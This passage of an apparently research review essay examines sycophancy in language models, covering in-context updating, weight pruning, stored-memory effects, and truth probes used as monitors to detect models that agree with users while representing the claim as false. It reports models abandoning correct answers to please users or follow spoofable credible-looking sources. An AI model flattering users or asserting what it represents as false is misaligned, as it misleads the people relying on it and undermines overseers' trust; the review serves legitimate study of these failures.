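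But a model can fail to recover without believing the falsehood. In an earlier run of this test across five models, 58 of 126 answers were not correct. Only 20 of those repeated the false claim, while 36 hedged or declined to answer. Dutta and colleagues caution that such answers do not identify an internal representation of the fact.

### A role and a claim together

The probe experiments differ in whether the model took on a role and whether earlier text had asserted the claims being tested.

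| Test | Model plays a part | Earlier text asserts the claims | Effect on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts after the chakra conversation | Yes | No | Ranking mostly holds |
| Historical characters set by a prompt | Yes | Mostly not | Modest relative shift |
| Story about life inside the sun | No | Yes, as fiction | Very little change |
| Chakra questions after the chakra conversation | Yes | Yes | Ranking reverses |

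The clearest reversal occurred when the model was playing a role and had already made the claims in that role. In the other rows, neither condition alone was enough to produce a reversal that clear. But the rows come from different models, probes and kinds of statement, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A direct test could have Gemma play Darwin and vary whether its earlier replies mention the aether. The improved persona probe, fitted beforehand and left unchanged, could score the claim in both versions. If the probe still ranked the modern answer higher after several replies about the aether, that would be good evidence that the model was representing a role. If the ranking reversed, it would be more likely that the model's working judgement had changed, although a different probe might still find the modern answer.

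## Claims made by users, documents and tools

A false claim in a prompt may come from the user, a retrieved document or a tool the model has called. When a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, researchers call it factual sycophancy and usually explain it as a bid for the user's approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that it is better understood as in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer because of information in the prompt, whoever supplied it. On this view, the model errs by giving an unsupported claim too much weight.

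Truth probes could detect when a model is only telling users what they want to hear, but they may not detect anything if the user's claim has changed the model's own assessment.

### One false claim from several sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard academic benchmark, and kept those that each model answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked as most plausible. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In one version, the answer came from a lookup tool that the tested model called.

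Every kind of source changed some answers, and credible sources changed them far more often than the user did. Models adopted a source's wrong answer more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 percent. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. However, a user's bare opinion influenced models more than a friend's did.

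How a claim reached the model mattered less than the evidence that seemed to support it. Most models followed an answer nearly as often when the user said a tool had returned it as when they received the tool's result directly.

Other studies also find that claims attributed to experts strongly influence language models. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), identical claims shift models' judgements more when the prompt attributes them to human experts than to friends or other language models. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations that represents expertise. Subtracting it restored a model's reliance on its own knowledge, while adding it made the model rely more on less credible endorsers.

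### Hiding the answer from the user

If models agree with the user to please them, they should agree less when the user cannot see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. They also told the models each time that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

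The models might have ignored these instructions, so the researchers checked that the models understood them and could act on them. They asked the models directly who would see the answer, and also gave them a choice between two options, RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the best choice depended on the audience.

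The result is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to please a particular observer, but weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour in training. Approval training could give a model a habit of agreeing that persists even when there is no one to please. Telling the models in both conditions that only correctness counted may also have reduced the difference the test was designed to detect.

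### Resistance to users and to corrections

A model can seem less sycophantic because it rarely changes its answer. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had initially got wrong, paired with claims that gave the correct answer. These made up half the questions in the comparison.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
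| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

These rates combine correct and incorrect suggestions, so the rate at which Sonnet accepted users' false claims may differ from 78 percent. Opus resisted users much more than Sonnet did, but it also resisted credible sources, including when they were right. A credible source had about 1.4 times the user's odds of changing Opus's answer and about 14 times the user's odds of changing Sonnet's. By that measure, Sonnet distinguished much more sharply between credible sources and users, even though it followed users more often.

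Differences between models could reflect only how confident each one was in its first answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tried to reduce sycophancy within each model, using system prompts and, for two open models, activation steering. The prompts mentioned only users, but they also made the models less likely to follow credible sources. Across these interventions, the reduction in sycophancy correlated with the reduction in following credible sources at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

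### Removing 1,000 weights

To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed weights that support sycophancy from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested how the models responded to credible sources. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it abandoned a correct answer after the user suggested a wrong one or questioned the right one. They used another 512 examples of ordinary questions and instructions to represent behaviour they wanted to preserve. Neither set contained claims from other sources.

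For each weight w, they estimated the effect of setting it to zero as

Δ = −w · ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the negative log-probability of the response. A positive Δ means that removing the weight should make the response less likely. For example, if w = 0.02 and the derivative is −5, then Δ = 0.1, and the response should become about 10 percent less likely.

A weight's pruning score is its average Δ over the sycophantic examples. Its preservation score is the average absolute value of Δ over the examples to be preserved. Within each weight matrix, the researchers protected the 0.005 percent of weights with the highest preservation scores. They ranked the others by pruning score and set the top 1,000 to zero, about one weight in ten million.

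The table shows how often the models gave in to the user on new questions, before and after pruning.

| Form of influence | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordings used to select the weights | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| User wants a particular answer | 57.7% | 38.7% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| User pushes back after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
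| User gives an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 72.1% | 45.5% |

Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed these rates by less than one percentage point. Targeted pruning did little general damage, with no benchmark score falling by more than four points. The pruned models still used some context, since they could learn the meanings of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt.

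But they became less responsive to credible sources. The next table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Credible source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User, correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Credible source, correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

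In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of correct claims by about half and that of wrong claims by 35 to 40 percent, so it weakened useful corrections more than harmful claims. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with correct claims losing 25 to 30 percent of their influence and wrong claims losing 36 to 42 percent.

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources. Of the 1,000 weights they selected, 39 percent in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, the overlaps were 85 and 70 percent. A set selected for recalling trivia overlapped with the sycophancy set by only about 1 percent.

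### What the shared weights might do

The pruning experiment is good causal evidence that sycophancy and updating from credible sources share some weights in these two models. It does not show that they are the same process, because most of the selected weights differed and both behaviours remained common after pruning. It also does not show that the frontier models work the same way.

The shared weights may simply make the model more likely to pick an option that the prompt recommends, rather than help it judge evidence. Claims that question the model's answer but suggest no alternative help test this, because they give the model no option to copy. In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of these claims by only 11 to 17 percent, so weaker copying could account for much of the larger reduction for claims that suggest an answer. In Qwen, pruning reduced the effect of claims without an alternative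 by 34 to 41 percent, which weaker copying does not explain.

The tests' shared format may also explain some of the overlap. Both selections used multiple-choice questions, whereas the trivia questions had open answers. However, the preservation set included ordinary multiple-choice questions, which should have protected many of the weights needed for that format.

The models' response to wishes is harder to explain as updating on evidence. A user who says "I'd be pleased if you said" a particular option gives no reason to think that option is correct. Yet Qwen gave in more often to wishes than to the wordings used to select the weights, and pruning those weights halved the effect. The model may have treated the wish as an instruction, or it may have learned to please users. In either case, the pruned weights are involved in more than updating on evidence.

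### The case for approval training

The approval account starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the language model produce answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues found that people in Anthropic's comparison data tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that optimising for such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). That paper also cites OpenAI's withdrawal of an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

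*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benade and Ariel Procaccia, notes that earlier evidence was mostly observational and did not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation method. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes their finding that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on bias in the comparison data. Training on human preferences therefore need not make a model more sycophantic.

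The approval account explains why models might flatter users about their poems or endorse their personal decisions. Pruning had no consistent effect on these forms of sycophancy, which suggests that they work differently from factual sycophancy. Approval training could also explain why users' wishes influence models and why an unsupported claim carries more weight from the user than from a friend. But it does not readily explain why models prefer a textbook's wrong answer to the user's, or why prompting models not to agree with users also weakens the effect of corrections from textbooks, both of which in-context updating explains.

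The two accounts are compatible, because one is about how training shaped the model and the other is about what happens when it answers. Approval training (RLHF) could have strengthened a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt. Comparing the same model before and after RLHF, on claims from both users and textbooks, would help to test this.

### Users and documents together

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) come close to that comparison in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on common-sense and mathematics questions, using prompts that contained claims from a user, a document, both or neither.

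The researchers estimated how much a correct claim from the user or the document multiplied the odds of a correct answer, then divided the user's figure by the document's. The ratio was below 1, meaning the document had more influence, in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. Post-training lowered the average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3.

The ratio can fall even when users gain influence, so a lower ratio doesn't necessarily count against the approval account, which suggests that users should gain influence. In Qwen3 8B with reasoning mode off, post-training increased the effect of a correct user claim about common-sense questions from a factor of 10.1 to 15.9. The document's effect rose slightly more, from 10.5 to 17.1. In Llama 3 8B, both effects fell sharply on mathematics questions. The study therefore doesn't show a consistent effect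 of post-training on how much models follow users.

Most of the models adopted a correct claim, on average, 78 to 90 percent of the time when their own answer was wrong, but kept a correct answer against a wrong claim only 31 to 41 percent of the time. The study's term for such models is "impressionable", which may be a little harsh, because a model given only an assertion has little basis for judging it beyond its own confidence and the description of the source.

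Fine-tuning on examples with different combinations of claims raised the rate at which Qwen3 8B kept its correct answer against wrong claims from 18 to 67 percent, but lowered its acceptance of correct claims from 92 to 65 percent. Its accuracy when the user and document disagreed still rose from 59.9 to 73.7 percent. In its reasoning mode, an instruction to rely only on its own knowledge improved its resistance to wrong claims from 45 to 57 percent without reducing its acceptance of correct ones, so the two are not completely linked.

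### Sources that only look credible

Models may also give credible sources more weight than they deserve. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how likely models considered different answers before and after receiving a claim. In their account,

odds after = (odds before)ᵏ × evidence factor.

A model that updates by Bayes' rule has k = 1, so its original odds count in full. On arithmetic questions, the nine models tested had k between 0.20 and 0.65. If k is 0.4, original odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right answer count as only about 6 to 1, before the claim itself is taken into account. k was lower for a tool result than for the same number from a user, so the models gave their original odds less weight when a tool contradicted them.

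Models sometimes adopted errors that they could recognise. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when solving the problem. In Llama, Kawada and Kellis could read the model's verdict from a direction in its activations, but shifting the activations along that direction hardly affected the answer. A probe can therefore read a correct verdict that has little influence on what the model says. The same kind of shift did affect Gemma's answers.

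Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar failure with invented statistics. Models read a workplace discussion in which one person's estimate differed from the others'. In some versions, this person gave a 95 percent confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 observations. With that many observations and a rate near 75 percent, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide. All six models usually spotted this error when they reviewed the claim on its own. In group discussions on three topics, impossible statistics still increased the person's influence about 74 percent as much as valid ones did.

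Probes on two of the models suggest why. When trained on one topic and tested on another, they could distinguish a suitable research method from inappropriate jargon (AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92) but could barely distinguish valid from impossible numbers (0.52 and 0.56). A probe that seems to measure a source's reliability may therefore detect only whether the source sounds methodical.

A prompt can also misstate where a claim came from. Kawada and Kellis point out that if a model judges a source only by the text, anyone who can imitate a tool's output gains that tool's authority. Preventing this requires verification outside the prompt, such as a cryptographic signature.

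### Stored user memories

Some assistants save information from earlier conversations and add it to later prompts. These saved memories are supplied context (C), unlike the knowledge in the model's weights (M). For example, if a user once said their school taught them that the Great Wall is visible from space, that false belief can appear in a later prompt even when the user does not mention it again.

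*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems that store and retrieve such memories. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was correct 74.3 percent of the time with no stored memories and 56.3 to 63.4 percent with them. Its answers matched the misleading memory 18.7 percent of the time even with no stored memories, and 32.0 to 42.7 percent with them, so the relevant figure is the increase.

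Better retrieval would not solve most of these problems. In three of the systems, used with Qwen3 8B, 61 to 62 percent of errors across the benchmark occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant information. When users had changed their preferences, one system led to the right answer 53 percent of the time if it retrieved only the new preference, but only 26 percent of the time if it retrieved both the old and the new.

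With the full conversation in the prompt, telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories cautiously improved accuracy by 31.6 points when a memory conflicted with evidence. But the instruction reduced accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have used the memory to personalise its answer. The prompts against sycophancy also reduced useful updating.

### Reading the author from activations

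A probe that identified who made a claim could help to interpret a high truth score. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether activations contain this information. They placed the same text in a message from the assistant, the user or the system, so that only the label and formatting of the message changed. Using D for the distance between the activations for two versions, they calculated

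R = D(user, system) / ½[D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)].

A low R means that the assistant's version is distinct from the other two. In this kind of comparison, 13 of 25 models marked their own messages internally, but only 7 of these could also reliably identify which messages were theirs when asked. Changing the activations along a few directions in each layer removed this ability and could make a model attribute a user's message to itself.

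In those 13 models, the user and system versions were closer to each other than to the assistant's. A probe may therefore separate the model's words from everyone else's more easily than it separates a user from another outside source. The study did not compare users with documents or tools. Formatting also matters. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages, and when the model answered without reasoning, removing that block lowered its probability of recognising its own messages from 0.79 to 0.10.

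In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a simple probe perfectly separated credible from less credible news outlets at every layer, but it could have done so by recognising their names. Under stricter tests, a usable credibility signal appeared only in layers 16 to 19. Probes can also detect whether a person or an AI wrote a text, as Laubrock found with German messages, news articles and textbook summaries. The models' own answers did not reflect this information, which can also be obtained without looking inside a language model.

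Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to recognise sycophantic responses and then froze it. Its AUROC was 1.0 on reworded versions of the same kind of suggestion but 0.79 when users pushed back after an answer. At its original threshold, it classified only 51 percent of the responses to pushback correctly. The activations still carried useful information about sycophancy, but the probe would have needed a new threshold for each kind of pressure.

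## Truth probes on sycophantic answers

A truth probe could work as a monitor that flags any answer it scores as false. Whether this catches sycophancy depends on what the probe tracks. In the table, the correct answer is Canberra, and a user or a document has claimed it is Sydney.

| Case | Answer | Is the model lying? | Probe follows memory | Probe follows context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim persuades the model | Sydney | No, but it is wrong | Flags it (false alarm) | No flag (correct) |
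| The model agrees but still represents the claim as false | Sydney | Yes | Flags it (correct) | No flag (misses the lie) |
| The model faithfully reports a document it would reject | Sydney, according to the document | No | Flags it (false alarm) | No flag (correct) |
| The model answers from memory | Canberra | No | No flag (correct) | Flags it (false alarm) |

Whenever the model answers "Sydney", the answer contradicts its memory and agrees with the context. A probe that follows memory therefore flags all three of these answers, while one that follows context flags none, so neither can single out the lie. Catching only the lie would require a probe that tracks what the model represents as true once it has taken the prompt into account. A developer who only wants to catch wrong answers may still find the memory probe useful, because it also flags the answer when the model has been persuaded.

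### Building a set of sycophantic lies

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary truth probes detect sycophancy. They trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and moral judgements. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and their probe was a logistic classifier applied to layer 33 activations averaged over the model's reply.

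For the sycophancy set, they first asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions with nothing else in the prompt. They then asked again after a short biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who says which option is right. If the model dropped its original answer for the expert's, they labelled the new answer a lie. The honest examples used the same question and biography, but the expert endorsed the model's original answer. Llama changed its answer 8.5 percent of the time, and less often when it had been confident or correct.

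The model agrees with the user in both classes, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting agreement. In the formula from the worked example, s = a·M + b·C, the user's endorsement adds b to both scores, so a changed answer scores b − a and an honest one scores b + a. A probe that depends only on the context would have an AUROC of 0.5, and one with any steady contribution from memory should have an AUROC of 1.

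Probes trained on the ordinary statements transferred well between the five kinds but scored only about 0.55 on the sycophancy set, so their directions evidently carried very little information about whether an answer matched the one the model had given without the user's claim. The claim may have suppressed the model's recall, as Paraselli and colleagues found with false statements about buildings and celebrities, or the model may have sincerely revised its answer.

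The format may also have contributed to the failure. A reply such as "I believe the best answer is (D)" looks nothing like the training statements, and its truth depends on a list of options earlier in the prompt. Scoring replies with right and wrong letters, without a biography in the prompt, would show how much of the failure comes from the format.

### True statements that count as lies

The expectation-inverted set tests whether a probe tracks literal truth or what the user has asked for. Ying and colleagues placed true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". False statements follow this instruction, so they count as honest, and true ones count as lies.

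With these labels, a probe that followed literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0, and one that followed the expected answer perfectly would have an AUROC of 1. The probes trained on ordinary statements again scored about 0.55, which could mean that the two influences nearly cancelled. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones, in line with its training labels.

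Training a single probe on all the sets together restored strong performance on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on one kind of data fail to find it. But that direction has to rank true statements higher in ordinary prompts and false ones higher after the instruction to be dishonest, so it does not simply track truth. (Ordinary training labels also fail to separate truth from the expected answer.)

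The probe's success on the sycophancy set is ambiguous too. Every changed answer in the set follows a claim that conflicts with the model's original answer, while every honest answer follows a claim that agrees with it. A probe could learn to detect this conflict, which is present whether the claim changed the model's belief or only its answer.

### Why the probes did not transfer

Ying and colleagues compared the directions of their probes with a version of cosine similarity that takes into account how much the activations vary:

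cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

where w_A and w_B are the directions of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The weighting matters because Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions.

Suppose the space has two dimensions, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But their weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, so the two probes give most statements similar scores.

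Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The 98 percent figure is less surprising given that the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe fitted on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with it should also do well. The measure also can't be used to predict a failure before labels from the new domain are available, because fitting the probe for that domain requires them.

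The researchers also repeatedly removed directions that worked across all the domains, then fitted new probes to what was left. They still found directions that classified one domain well and the others at about chance. They call this mix of general and domain-specific directions in the same activations the truthfulness spectrum.

### Base models and steering

Factual probes transferred better to sycophancy in base models than in chat models. Probes trained on all but the moral statements scored 0.74 on the sycophancy set in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In Qwen2.5, the difference appeared only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly.

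Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The first claim reasonably describes the Llama results, but the second is doubtful. A change in how well a probe transfers does not explain why a model would agree more often, and chat models do not always do so. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from four families on the same questions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base models gave way to false claims at least as often as the instruction-tuned models.

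Steering separated the general direction from the specific ones. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 8B along each direction and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5 percent. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it further. These are small effects, but they suggest that a direction can be useful for detection without helping to make a model more truthful. The researchers' explanation is that the general direction mixes variation due to facts with variation due to sycophancy.

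### Lying or sincere revision

A model can change its answer without lying. If a physics professor has considered a question carefully and disagrees with the model, an uncertain model has some reason to reconsider. Under Shapira and colleagues' in-context updating account, the model is revising its answer, though it may give the professor's claim too much weight.

There is some evidence that smaller models do not weigh credentials in this way. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters each. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the models agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time on average, and the user's claim to be a beginner or a professor changed any model's rate by at most 4.4 percent. This counts against careful updating, but the models were not necessarily lying, because they may have treated any stated opinion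 as strong evidence.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model gives the correct answer to a neutral prompt. This excludes cases where the model didn't know the answer, but not cases where the user persuaded it. *BeliefScope* (2026) varies evidence and social pressure independently, so researchers can see which of them changed an answer. It also warns that a model may cite the evidence to explain its answer even when something else helped change the answer.

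*BrokenMath* (2025) considers whether models that try to prove a user's false theorem believe it. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite of each false theorem, and it tried in 97.7 percent of cases. They treat this as clear evidence of sycophancy. The result rules out a fixed belief in the false theorems, but a model that accepted whatever the prompt asserted would have behaved the same way.

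A model that is only going along with others should return to its own answer when asked privately. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), language models discussed questions in a group and also answered outside the chat. When asked specifically for their own views, the models kept 86.4 percent of their false private answers and returned to the truth for 9.1 percent. In more than half of the turns where a model privately gave the false answer, its public message hedged on the claim or ignored it. These models had often changed their private answers without openly agreeing, the opposite of what one would expect from flattery. The discussion could still have influenced the private answers.

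### Whether the correct answer survives

If a model agrees with a user's claim but still represents it as false, its activations should contain some trace of its original answer. Wang and colleagues looked for one with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a preference for the correct option normally developed from around layer 16, but when the user stated a wrong opinion, no strong preference for it formed at any layer.

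The logit lens can only detect information that is already in the form the model uses for its output. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, therefore trained probes on individual attention heads. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked alone and wrongly when the prompt included the user's opinion. In the same Llama model, the opinion began to reach the last token of the prompt at about layer 12, and the model began to retrieve an answer at layer 17.

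The heads that retrieve the answer strongly encoded the correct option when the user gave no opinion, but the user's option when the user gave one. The earlier heads that carry the opinion did not strongly encode the correct option in either case. Eight of the 10 most important heads were the same when the user described an answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element, so they were not simply copying words. Switching off a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama with little loss of accuracy, so the model could still retrieve the right answer once the opinion no longer reached the last token.

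By contrast, when the user only objected and asked "Are you sure?", several heads strongly encoded the correct answer while the model was abandoning it. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. However, the model had given the correct answer in its previous turn, so the heads could have taken it from the conversation instead of from memory.

Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a linear probe to identify the correct option from Llama 3.1 8B's activations on 400 humanities questions that the model answered correctly with over 80 percent confidence. They then applied the probe unchanged to prompts that endorsed a wrong option. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

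| Source of the wrong answer | Model adopts it | Probe identifies the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| The user asserts it | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| The user's message quotes three models that agree on it | 75.8% | 18.8% |
| The same arguments appear as the model's own replies | 97.8% | 1.5% |
| The same arguments appear as a tool result | 98.0% | 0.8% |

When the model was rarely right, so was the probe, probably because it had learned to predict the answer the model was about to give. The model answered every training prompt correctly, so the training data could not distinguish the model's answer from the correct one. These figures come from the final layer, and each prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", so the model was about to write the letter. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) similarly uses activations from reasoning models to predict how strongly they favour the correct answer over the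 user's. These predictions can be useful, but they do not show whether the model represents its answer as true.

An experiment on the same Llama model gives some evidence that the pressure had not simply suppressed the correct answer in favor of the wrong one. Kumarappan and Mujoo took the 100 internal features that the pressure had changed most and reset them to their usual values. The probability of the endorsed wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but that of the correct answer rose by only 3.5. Most of the difference went to the other two wrong options.

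### The case that models know and agree anyway

Pandey (2026) argues the opposite in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that respond most to a user's wrong claim are also among those that respond most to false statements. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's sycophancy rate from 28 to 81 percent but barely changed its accuracy in judging statements. The heads help this model resist false claims, but that does not show that their signal was present whenever the model gave in.

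Pandey's probes have the same limitation. They learn to separate prompts where the user is wrong from those where the user is right, regardless of how the model then answers. When applied to plain true and false statements, they had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Gemma resisted most wrong claims, so its probe could have learned mainly from those cases.

Qwen3-8B is a stronger case, since it agreed with every wrong claim in a held-out set and its probe still had an AUROC of 0.85. But it was right only half the time when asked whether plain statements were true or false. It may have a general tendency to say yes, which would explain why it could represent a claim as false and still agree.

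Pandey attributes Ying and colleagues' much lower scores to their use of logistic probes, which can pick up features specific to one task. This is hard to accept because Pandey's own successful probe is also described as logistic. The choice of examples seems more likely to matter, since Ying and colleagues scored answers in which the model always agreed with the user, while Pandey scored prompts before the model had replied.

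Pandey also looked for signs that a model first favours the correct answer and then overrides it, using the logit lens to compare trials in which the model resisted with trials in which it gave in. The difference between the two groups peaked before the final layer in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but not in Llama 3.1 70B. This difference does not show which answer the model favoured midway through the trials in which it gave in.

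There is therefore only weak evidence that small models retain a hidden correct answer when a user openly states an opinion. Activations can indicate that the user is wrong, but the heads that normally retrieve the correct answer retrieve the user's answer instead. Results could differ under other forms of pressure or in larger models. In the persona experiments, a suitable probe could still read the assistant's true answer while the model played someone else.

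McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test would help here, because multiple-choice questions already include wrong options that the user never mentions. Researchers could take only the trials in which the model gave the user's wrong answer and check whether a probe still scores the correct option above one of these unmentioned options. The probe would have to score each option separately, not just the answer the model chose.

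### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Some probes learn to recognise when a model gives in to the user, rather than whether its answer is true. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains such probes on cases where the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagrees. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compare this factual sycophancy with opinion sycophancy, in which a model moves from a neutral position to endorsing the user's opinion.

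Their conversations began with a scripted exchange in which the assistant corrected the user's false claim or declined to take a side. The user then pushed back, and the tested model wrote the next reply. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human annotator agreed with 88 percent of the labels in a sample. The logistic probes read the activations at the end of the reply.

| Model | Training data | AUROC on factual sycophancy | AUROC on opinion sycophancy |
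|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, the two kinds of sycophancy look much alike. Opinions have no agreed truth value, so a probe that works on both kinds is probably detecting that the model has given in, not that it has said something false. In Llama, a probe trained on one kind detects the other poorly, but a probe trained on both reaches an AUROC of 0.92 on each.

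These probes read a finished reply, so they may partly detect phrases such as "you're right", which a text classifier could also find. The steering results make it less likely that the probes detect only wording. In Gemma, the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each direction could change both behaviours. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, and each direction worked much better on its own kind of sycophancy. Steering Llama with two separate directions cut opinion sycophancy to as little as 7 percent and factual sycophancy to 9 percent, compared with 14 and 11 percent for a combined direction.

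A high AUROC here still doesn't distinguish persuasion from pretence. Both produce a reply that gives in, and the labels record only the reply.

### Using a probe to challenge false premises

A probe can help decide when a model should check a user's assumptions, even if it doesn't settle whether the model is lying. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on Reddit questions, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. The probe reads the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model answers. Human annotators provided the labels.

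The models rarely objected to these assumptions unless told to. In a test with 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74 percent of the false-premise questions but also 57 percent of the sound ones, in one case by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Wagner then gave this instruction only for the 35 percent of questions that the probe rated most suspect.

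| Policy | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: sound premises challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell the model to check | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Check a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Check the 35% the probe selects | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The probe did better than random selection, so limiting the number of challenges does not fully explain its benefit. On Llama, it detected false premises with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for asking the model directly whether the premise was sound and 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the words of the question. The activations therefore contained some information about the premise that the model's direct answers did not reflect.

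In this balanced test on Llama, the probe raised the share of challenges aimed at false premises from 56 to 75 percent. If only a quarter of the questions had false premises, as in the original data, the share would rise from about 30 to 50 percent, so about half the challenges would still be mistaken. Both gains are smaller than the rough tripling of precision that Wagner reports.

Correctly challenging a premise also requires knowing what is wrong with it. When Llama received the instruction on every question, only 47 percent of its responses to false premises matched the annotators' corrections in an automatic comparison. Some of the other responses replaced the user's error with a new one.

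## Training labels that cannot tell truth from the expected answer

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu argues that when a truth probe scores far below chance on a model that lies, the cause may be the probe's training labels rather than the model hiding or losing the truth. If every training example comes from a situation in which the model should answer truthfully, the true answer is always the expected one too, so the labels do not determine which of the two the probe learns.

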